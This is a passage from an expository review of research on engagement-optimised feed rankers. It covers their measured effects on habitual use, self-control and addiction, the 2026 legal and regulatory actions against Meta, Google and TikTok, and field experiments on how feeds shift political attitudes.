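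*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports bigger gains in viewing. Pinterest engineers tested a reinforcement-learning system on 40 million users of a video platform. People watched 8.85 per cent more videos, and the number they watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.81 per cent. But the engineers compared the system with a "one-step" policy that ranked videos only by the probability that the user would save them. Commercial feeds usually combine many predictions, so almost any other system would have had a lot of room to increase viewing over this one.

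RecoMind's reward was also predicted saves, added up over the session with a discount factor (γ) of 0.75. A save ten videos later therefore counted for about 6 per cent of an immediate one, so the reward encouraged longer sessions but not return visits the next week. Saves rose by only 3.69 per cent, much less than viewing. The system probably learned to keep people watching because users who leave can't save anything, even though its reward did not include watch time.

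Pinterest has also looked for early signs that people are forming a habit. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day a week for two weeks. About 4 per cent of them then became regular visitors, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers used a statistical model to look for behaviour that preceded this change. People who saved images or followed a long chain from one image to related ones were more likely to become regular visitors, while those who skimmed many topics were less likely to, after adjusting for how much they had seen. The researchers then trained the ranking system to favour posts that lead to the behaviour linked with regular use.

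The engineers tried two other rewards. One favoured posts that users engaged with despite their being outside their existing interests, which amounts to deliberately encouraging preferences to shift. The proportion of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18 per cent. The other penalised posts that people open and abandon almost at once. Its first version improved the overall figures for the home feed, but only longer measurement revealed that less regular users were coming back less often. The engineers fixed this by setting a different time limit for those users.

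*Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes training Pinterest's system to predict which posts a user would save and then return to within a week. The test lasted two months, with about 12 million people in each group.

| Test | Compared with | Viewing or time | Returning users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, short videos | Kuaishou's existing feed | Watch time +0.131% | Weekly retention +0.021% |
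| Ben Ayed and colleagues | Ranking by predicted saves alone | Long watches +15.81% | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, reward for deeper sessions | Pinterest's existing home feed | Total time +0.10% | Weekly active users +0.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Pinterest's existing related-images feed | Total time +0.39% | Active users +0.10% |

Except for RecoMind, which was compared with a weak baseline, these systems changed the average person's use by well under half a per cent. Training a system on users' later behaviour does strengthen habits, as the theory of long-horizon training predicts, but the published gains so far are tiny.

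### Why small gains can hide a large effect

An A/B test compares a new version of a feed with the current one, which is usually the product of years of earlier tests. Suppose people would spend 60 minutes a day on an unranked feed, and past optimisation has raised this to 90. A new version that adds 0.13 per cent brings them to 90 minutes and 7 seconds. The test measures only the 7 seconds, not the 30 minutes added by earlier optimisation. A hundred successive gains of 0.13 per cent would compound to about 14 per cent, although in practice improvements often overlap and add up to less.

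*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of the whole ranking system by removing it. The study, run with Meta's help in late 2020, gave some Facebook and Instagram users three months of a feed that showed the newest posts first. It reports that these users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook, and about a tenth less on Instagram, than those who kept the ranked feed. That is over a hundred times the gain from Kuaishou's new model.

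But people would spend more time on a ranked feed even without conditioning, because it saves them the trouble of looking for posts they like, so the figure of a fifth doesn't measure conditioning either. The experiment also left notifications, likes and endless scrolling in place, so it didn't test everything a platform does to hold attention.

Longer-term trends are even harder to interpret. In *Addictive design on online platforms*, a European Parliament research service briefing, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) put average TikTok use at 137 minutes a day, up from 27 in 2019. This growth fits Chollet's prediction that feeds would gain influence as deep learning spread through them, but the pandemic, a much larger supply of videos and the departure of less interested users could also explain it.

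### Likes as rewards

None of these tests examines how a habit forms. Conditioning theory predicts that people will do more of whatever earns them rewards, and on social media the most obvious reward is a like.

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether likes affect how soon people post again, using more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and three hobby forums. They borrowed a model from experiments in which a hungry animal decides how fast to press a lever for food. Pressing quickly takes effort, but waiting means missing food. The animal misses more by waiting when food comes at a higher rate, so it should press faster. With likes in place of food, the model predicts shorter gaps between posts when a person's recent posts have earned more likes. It described the timing of real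 posts better than models in which likes made no difference.

Records of this kind can't rule out other explanations. Someone on an exciting holiday, for example, may post more and also get more likes because the pictures are better. So the researchers also ran an experiment, controlling the likes that 176 people received for sharing captioned pictures on an imitation of Instagram. People posted faster when likes were plentiful, so at least some of the effect is causal.

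The experiment varied how many likes people got, but it did not test the finding of Skinner's that people most often apply to social media. He found that unpredictable rewards produce behaviour that persists after the rewards stop. Testing this would require comparing people who get the same number of likes on regular and irregular schedules, then taking the likes away. The comparison of feeds with slot machines depends on this finding, which the experiment left untested. Most users also post rarely and scroll a lot, and the reward for scrolling is presumably the next good video rather than likes.

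Likes can influence what people post as well as how often. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users expressed more outrage the day after their outraged tweets had earned more likes and retweets than usual. The effect was small, with double the feedback associated with a 2 to 3 per cent increase in outrage the next day. People in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage overall but responded less to feedback, perhaps because they already had the habit.

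In two further experiments, 240 people chose between outraged and neutral tweets on a simulated Twitter. They learned to choose outraged tweets more often when those earned more likes. Because the researchers again set the rewards, the result supports a causal effect, though participants made only a few dozen choices and had no real reputation at stake.

These studies support the main idea of Chollet's loop, in which approval from other users trains a person without their knowing it. The feed ranker contributes indirectly, by deciding how many people see a post and can like it. If outrage gets more engagement, a ranker trained on engagement will show it to more people, it will get more likes, and its writer will learn to produce more of it, even if no system aims at that result. Neither study measured how much the ranker adds to what the writer would have learned from an audience of friends.

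### Habit, self-control and addiction

Heavy use may just mean that people enjoy an app, so evidence of harm has to show that they use it more than they want to. In public debate, people often call all heavy use addiction, without separating habits, self-control problems and clinical addiction. A habit is behaviour that becomes more likely because a person has done it before, and they may be happy with it. Someone has a self-control problem if they do something more than they would have chosen in advance. Clinical addiction is a persistent loss of control despite serious harm, often with craving or withdrawal. The two main diagnostic manuals include gambling disorder but have no diagnosis of social media addiction.

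Allcott, Gentzkow and Song designed an experiment to measure habits and self-control separately (*Digital Addiction*, 2022). In the spring of 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit, they paid some people $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over about three weeks. This group cut 56 minutes a day. If there were no habit involved, use should have gone straight back up when the payments ended. In fact it was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that. The economists describe this with a "habit stock" S, which makes further use more attractive:

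S ← ρ(S + x)

Here x is use in the current period and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the habit stock S that survives into the next. A few weeks of lower use shrink S, so people want the apps less for a while, even when nobody is paying them to cut back.

To measure self-control problems, the study gave other participants an app that let them set daily limits on their own future use. People who always follow their plans would not need such limits, but participants set them, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. From these results, the economists' model estimates that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use in the long run, about twice the cut that people made when they could set limits. The study took place in the first months of the pandemic and counted web browsing, so it can't isolate the effect of ranked feeds. Still, it is some of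 the best evidence that a substantial part of the time people spend on these apps is time they would rather not spend.

Experiments in which people give up an app support the same conclusion. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks in 2018. This freed about an hour a day and made them slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations (SD). Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook's mobile app about 22 per cent less than the control group. In a larger study of the 2020 election period, about 35,000 people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for one week or six. The longer break improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 SD for Facebook and 0.04 SD for Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the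 52nd.

These gains are real but very small for someone giving up a product said to resemble a drug. Participants in the 2018 study also typically wanted about $100 to go without Facebook for four weeks, so most of them saw some value in it.

People can also be stuck with an app for reasons unrelated to conditioning. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that American university students would need to be paid $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed. The same students would have paid $28 on average for everyone, including themselves, to leave. They were on TikTok partly because everyone else was. Requiring a less compelling feed would not solve that problem, and neither would better self-control.

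Clinical addiction appears to be much rarer than unwanted use. Anderson and Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, surveyed 380 American Instagram users. Of these, 18 per cent agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2 per cent had symptoms that would put them at risk of addiction. In a second study of 824 users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed themselves more. Calling a habit an addiction may therefore make it harder to change.

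Two per cent of 380 is about eight people, too few for a reliable estimate of prevalence. But if the same share held across Instagram's users worldwide, it would be tens of millions of people. Someone who overestimates their addiction may still be right that they use the app too much. Negreiro and Anaç cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which nearly half of American teenagers said they spent too much time on social media. That figure is compatible with both the 31 per cent and the 2 per cent, because a self-control problem is much more common than an illness.

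### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), her lawyers produced internal Meta documents, including a memo with the finding that Instagram was four times as likely as rival apps to draw 11-year-old users back. The defence pointed to medical records of abuse at home and to her therapist's notes, which contained no mention of social media as a factor.

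The companies argued that no scientific proof links social media to mental illness. Google also said that the case misunderstood YouTube, which it called a streaming platform. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused a new trial in June and that both companies filed notices of appeal in July. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

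The verdict is limited as evidence of cause in three ways. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which allows for other, perhaps larger, causes. Jurors in an American civil case also need only find this more likely than not. And nobody can observe how the girl would have grown up without Instagram. Experiments estimate such effects by comparing groups, but the jurors had to judge from testimony.

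The features at issue also make the verdict harder to use as evidence about AI. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the lawyers concentrated on design: infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. Infinite scroll and autoplay don't need machine learning. The ranking system that chooses what comes next presumably makes both more effective, but the jury did not have to separate its effect from theirs. The internal documents are more informative about motive, since they suggest that Meta wanted children to form a habit and measured whether they did.

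The case was a test for about 2,000 other lawsuits. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) reports that jury selection in a second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, began on 28 October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) notes that it is only the second trial with individual plaintiffs who allege deliberately addictive design. Even many similar verdicts could not establish how common such harm is, because they would mostly concern people whom lawyers selected for having suffered.

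### The European Commission's findings on TikTok

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) lists TikTok's highly personalised recommendations among its addictive features, alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. In line with conditioning theory, the Commission argues that constantly "rewarding" users with new content feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode".

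The Commission based its view on TikTok's internal data, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it, and that its screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks and adapt the recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

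The Digital Services Act does not mention addictive design. Negreiro and Anaç explain that the legal argument relies instead on the Act's requirement that very large platforms assess and reduce risks to health and to minors. A company can break that rule by assessing a risk carelessly, even if no one has been harmed. The finding is therefore weaker evidence of cause than the verdict, although the Commission had access to data that outside researchers rarely see. If it publishes those data with a final decision, they could be more useful than the decision itself.

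The European Commission had not reached a final decision in its TikTok case when Isola (2026) reviewed it on 9 November in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* By then the Commission had added two more preliminary findings, one in July on the protection of minors and one on 6 November on "rabbit holes". The latest comes closest to the mechanism that worries Tennenbaum and Chollet. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when that is a stream of videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

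A system trained only on immediate responses would do the same, so the pattern doesn't show that TikTok's feed has learned to make people sad. Pinterest's engineers also use the term "rabbit hole" for chains of related images, and they now reward their ranking system for starting them. Someone planning a kitchen may have come to Pinterest for such a chain.

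## What feeds do to political attitudes

When Chollet warned in 2018 that feeds could steer opinion, The Verge replied that political loyalties are tied to identity and hardly move. Neither had evidence from experiments on real feeds. Since then, researchers have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of people and surveyed them afterwards. Some survey questions cover issues and current events, such as immigration or the war in Ukraine. Others measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the opposing one. People usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

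### Meta's experiments in the 2020 election

The largest experiments came from a partnership between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 American presidential election. Meta stated in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it had not paid the academics and that they had worked with full independence. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous and transparent but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence (quoted in Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

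*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one of these experiments, in which a chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about a fifth. The experiment ran from late September to late December with about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

The chronological feed contained more political content on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of what people saw, and the share from the opposing side also fell slightly, because more posts came from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. But after three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in affective polarization, issue polarization or political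 knowledge.

In one Facebook experiment, researchers removed every reshared post from people's feeds. People saw less political news and knew less about current events, but their polarization did not measurably change. In a related experiment, researchers cut posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third for three months and found no measurable effect on any of the eight political attitudes they measured.

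One likely reason is that politics is a small part of Facebook. Posts linking to political news made up only 3.9 per cent of what American adults saw there during the election period, so even a large change to political content leaves most of the feed unchanged. People also hear about a presidential election from many other sources.

With samples this large, the experiments would probably have detected a strong polarizing effect if removing the ranking could undo it within three months. However, participants' friends kept their ranked feeds, and the posts those friends reshared still reached the participants. Some participants who lost the ranked feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also rank their content.

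### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the ranked feed had changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, which affected the feed used as the comparison.

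Using separate Facebook data on news article views, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues think the emergency measures could explain a considerable part of that difference.

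For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. If the measures cut the ranked feed's number by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, it would have had about 78 without them (59 / 0.76). That is still fewer than in the chronological feed, but the gap is much smaller. This estimate is rough, and the true correction could be larger or smaller, because the measures covered only part of the experiment, a surge in election rumours may have hidden some of their effect, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

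The control group spent part of the study on an unusually cautious feed, so if Facebook's ordinary feed polarizes people more than a chronological one, this experiment could have missed it. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company that knows researchers are studying it could improve its algorithm during the study, though they don't claim that Meta did.

The null result is good evidence about one version of Facebook during one autumn, but the test would be hard to repeat. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that another such collaboration with Meta is not going to happen, which makes it hard to know how far the results generalise. The feed has also changed since, as the title of *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) indicates.

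### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues removed ranking from the feeds of people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did the same and also introduced ranking to people who had been using a chronological feed. They didn't need the company's help because X lets users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following".

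In the summer of 2023, researchers recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 people completed the study. At the start, 76 per cent used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. About half of each group therefore switched feeds, which produced two experiments: one on turning the algorithm on, among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and one on turning it off, among the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed.

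Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

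An index combining all the questions on policies and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of that size would take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, though the sample was too small to be sure.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions, even though this group was three times as large as the other. Partisanship and affective polarization did not change in either direction. The Verge's point about identity therefore held up for party loyalty, but people's views on current issues were easier to shift.

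To find out what the algorithm promoted, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the ranked one. Liberal posts were more common in both feeds, and their share was only one point higher in the ranked feed, at 33 per cent. Posts from political activists made up 21.5 per cent of the chronological feed and 27.3 per cent of the ranked one, while the share from news organisations was 26.7 per cent in the chronological feed and 11.3 per cent in the ranked one. The experiment can't separate the effect of seeing more conservative activists from the effect of seeing less news.

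### Why switching off may change nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts from X accounts they don't follow, and users who like those posts may start following the accounts. Those accounts' posts then also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off removes the ranking but keeps the sources it introduced.

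The researchers checked this with the follow lists of 2,387 participants. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8 per cent of those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues also found that, after the seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched the algorithm on than for those who hadn't. They would therefore have kept seeing more of these posts with the algorithm off. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

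If the same thing happens on Facebook, the Meta result is weaker evidence than it seems that ranking doesn't affect political attitudes. Most participants had used a ranked feed for years before the experiment. If ranking had influenced which pages and groups they joined, the chronological feed would mostly have shown them the same pages and groups in a different order. Finding no effect after that change therefore doesn't show whether ranking had already influenced their attitudes a lot or not at all.

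Experiments in which people quit a platform fit this explanation, because quitting also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that giving up Facebook for four weeks in 2018 reduced political polarization. Giving it up before the 2020 election seems to have reduced support for Trump, though that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But people who quit also lose everything else on the platform, so these studies can't isolate the role of follow lists.

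People who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, since the ranked feed is the default. They were slightly older and better educated, and they used X more for news. The results held after statistical adjustment for such differences, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, could make people both choose the chronological feed and react more strongly to the ranked one. The researchers also didn't switch anyone to the ranked feed and then back, so they inferred from the follow lists that the new opinions would last. A direct test would return some people to the chronological feed after seven weeks and survey them again months later.

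The algorithm introduces people to new sources, and they keep following the ones they like. This mechanism isn't operant conditioning, because it doesn't depend on rewarding a behaviour until it becomes a habit, but it could still make a feed's influence hard to undo. Offering users a chronological feed, a popular reform proposal, would do little for people whose follow lists already reflect years of recommendations.

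### Re-ranking feeds by hostility

Other researchers have used their own software to re-rank a platform's feed before users see it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024, published in *Science* in 2025). Their browser extension intercepted the ranked feed, and a language model scored each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four kinds counted as hostile. Before the intervention, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

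The study lasted ten days, and the extension did not change the feeds for the first three. It then moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people, cutting their exposure by 91 per cent. For others, it added about 11 hostile posts a day from their own political side, raising exposure by 23 per cent. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on the feeling thermometer, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that almost reach zero, but two separate experiments that shifted attitudes in opposite directions, as predicted, are more convincing than either alone. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in US polarization. Most participants said they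 hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

Emotions changed faster than warmth did, and the change faded sooner. In questions the extension displayed while people scrolled, those with less hostile feeds reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those with more hostile feeds about 5 points more. The survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in anger. Piccardi and colleagues did not survey people again later, so nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasted.

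The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their political opponents, but it does not establish whether X's own algorithm makes people more hostile. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that the algorithm amplifies hostile posts because political posts get more engagement than others. In their data, however, hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. A ranker trained on engagement would therefore tend to favor political posts, but not necessarily the hostile ones among them.

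### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A much longer test came from a competition in which researchers proposed rankings that might improve relations between political opponents. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested three entries and two rankings of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, for six months around the 2024 election. Their 9,386 participants used a browser extension that altered their feeds in one of five ways, or not at all:

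- moving up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- doing the same while moving down insults and outrage;
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- replacing them with political posts likely to interest both sides;
- adding news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings.

Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (SD), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other fell by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler toward their own. The rankings that added news and demoted outrage had the largest effects, each a little over 0.04 SD, but the study was too small to show whether the five rankings differed in their effects.

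Of the ten main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, only polarization, time on the platforms and the quality of people's experience changed significantly. Support for partisan violence, empathy for opponents, knowledge of the news and well-being did not. The effect on polarization barely met the usual standard of significance, so it is fragile on its own. It is more believable because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar effect.

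With the altered feeds, people spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The increase on X, under a ranking with a different purpose, suggests that its usual feed was not the best possible one for holding attention. A company might therefore be able to reduce polarization without losing much engagement. However, users rated their experience slightly worse, mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

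The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary for general readers, suggests that the Meta studies found no effect on polarization because they tested different changes. A chronological feed alters many things at once, some of which may cancel out. Guess and colleagues found that it showed people less incivility but more untrustworthy content. The summary also calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The experiment can't support that, because the final survey took place while the new rankings were still running.

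### Experiments on YouTube recommendations

A more specific fear is that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers step by step to more extreme videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments, which recruited 8,883 people to use an imitation of YouTube with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage.

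In the first three experiments, people watched a video and then chose from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Some people got two recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched, and others got three. The more slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Policy opinions hardly changed. The few significant effects all came from one experiment, and the largest was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

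In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose what to watch. They saw either a series of videos that became more extreme or one that stayed at the same level, and the difference had no detectable effect on their opinions. Moderates did shift slightly toward whichever side their videos took, so the survey could detect persuasion.

These results are strong evidence against quick radicalisation on those two issues. They are much weaker evidence about conditioning, because conditioning depends on repetition and the average session lasted 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues accept that months or years of exposure, or videos on less familiar topics, could have an effect.

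Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to study the real YouTube. For each of 125 real users, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then continued with the videos the person had watched next, while the other three picked only from YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. When an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions largely disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

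Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewers' own preferences matter most, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. For that period, the result is hard to reconcile with a recommender that has learned to make viewers more partisan. But their method counts whatever a person watches beyond the recommendations as that person's preference, which earlier recommendations may have helped form. If years of recommendations led someone to a far-right channel that they now visit directly, the method counts those visits as their own choice. The follow lists on X raise the same difficulty, since earlier recommendations may have shaped them too.

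### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | Change | People and length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, ranked feed to chronological | About 44,000; three months | None detected |
| Iyer, on like-minded sources | Facebook, a third fewer like-minded posts | About 23,000; three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | X, chronological feed to ranked | 1,206; seven weeks | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative; affective polarization unchanged |
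| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | X, ranked feed to chronological | 3,759; seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | X, hostile posts moved down | 727; ten days | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | X, hostile posts added | 529; ten days | 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, five new rankings | 9,386; six months | Affective polarization 0.03 SD lower |
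| Liu and colleagues | Imitation YouTube, slanted or increasingly extreme videos | 8,883; one session | Mostly none; at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Feeds can change political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues provide the best evidence that a commercial feed does this in normal use, and Piccardi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the order of posts can be a cause. The average effects are mostly small, and many of the people affected would not notice them. Even the largest effect, on X, is far from the control over opinion that Chollet described.

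The effects also depend on the platform and the attitude. X is unusually political, and nearly half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded were about politics, so a change in ranking there affects far more political content than on Facebook. Seven weeks of using X's algorithmic feed changed people's opinions on current events but not their affective polarization, though researchers could change that by targeting hostile posts directly.

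There is less evidence that these effects persist. Anger faded within days, but changes in which accounts people follow probably last much longer. No experiment in the table measured attitudes months after a feed returned to normal.

### The system, its owner and its users

An experiment that switches on a platform's algorithm measures the combined effect of what the ranking network has learned, the weights and rules the company has set, and the posts users write. Tennenbaum's argument is mainly about what the network has learned. If X's feed moved people to the right because its owner wanted it to, that would be a case of a powerful person using a tool.

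Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months when the experiment began, but did not endorse Trump until about a year later. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. Musk's ownership therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it could have contributed by 2023.

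A simpler explanation for the shift in opinion is engagement. Posts in X's ranked feed had almost five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever political content gets the most attention, which on X in 2023 happened to be conservative. On this view, the shift was a by-product, and the same kind of system could push people to the left where left-wing posts were more popular.

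Differences between platforms are consistent with this. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, used simulated users with a range of political leanings and found that the recommendations leaned left. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican skew in what automated accounts received. Public measures such as views, likes, comments and shares did not explain the skew. This doesn't show that anyone at TikTok intended it, because a ranker predicts how each individual will respond, and public totals are only a rough guide to that.

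The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an online experiment that isolated the effect of ranking by using the same pool of posts throughout. First, 500 liberals and conservatives voted on 72 short posts. Another 1,000 people then saw three of these posts on each topic, chosen by one of five rules. The rule that favoured posts popular with a person's own political side left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other rule did, although they rated its posts as more insightful. Posts that both sides liked increased agreement in some cases.

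In this experiment, choosing posts by what pleases a person's own side was enough to polarize people slightly. Neither an owner's politics nor the supply of posts can explain the differences between the groups. However, people saw only a few posts and answered questions right afterwards, and the selection rule was a simple count of votes rather than a trained network.

### What nobody has measured

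The longest of these experiments lasted six months, while many people have used ranked feeds for more than a decade. Over that time, small effects could accumulate, level off, or fade as people get used to the feed, and the experiments were too short to show which happens. The participants were also adults who already used social media, so the results can't show how a ranked feed affects teenagers who have never used any other kind.

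In experiments on real feeds, researchers have changed the feeds of scattered individuals, never of a whole network at once, and compared them with a control group on the same platform. If an algorithm makes politicians and journalists write angrier posts, both groups see those posts, so the comparison can't measure that effect. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better across an entire platform, because less polarized people share less polarizing material and writers would adapt to what the new ranking rewards. The same reasoning suggests that experiments on individuals could underestimate the harm existing feeds do. To measure such effects, researchers would have to assign whole communities or countries to different feeds, which only a platform or a government could arrange.

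A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a vulnerable minority. If a feed moved one person in a hundred by 3 SD and left everyone else alone, the average would move by 0.03 SD, about as much as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Liu and colleagues say they could not have detected a small group of highly susceptible viewers with their samples.

The experiments also don't test whether a feed changes opinions more when it is trained on months of engagement instead of immediate clicks.

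## Systems built on purpose to change behaviour

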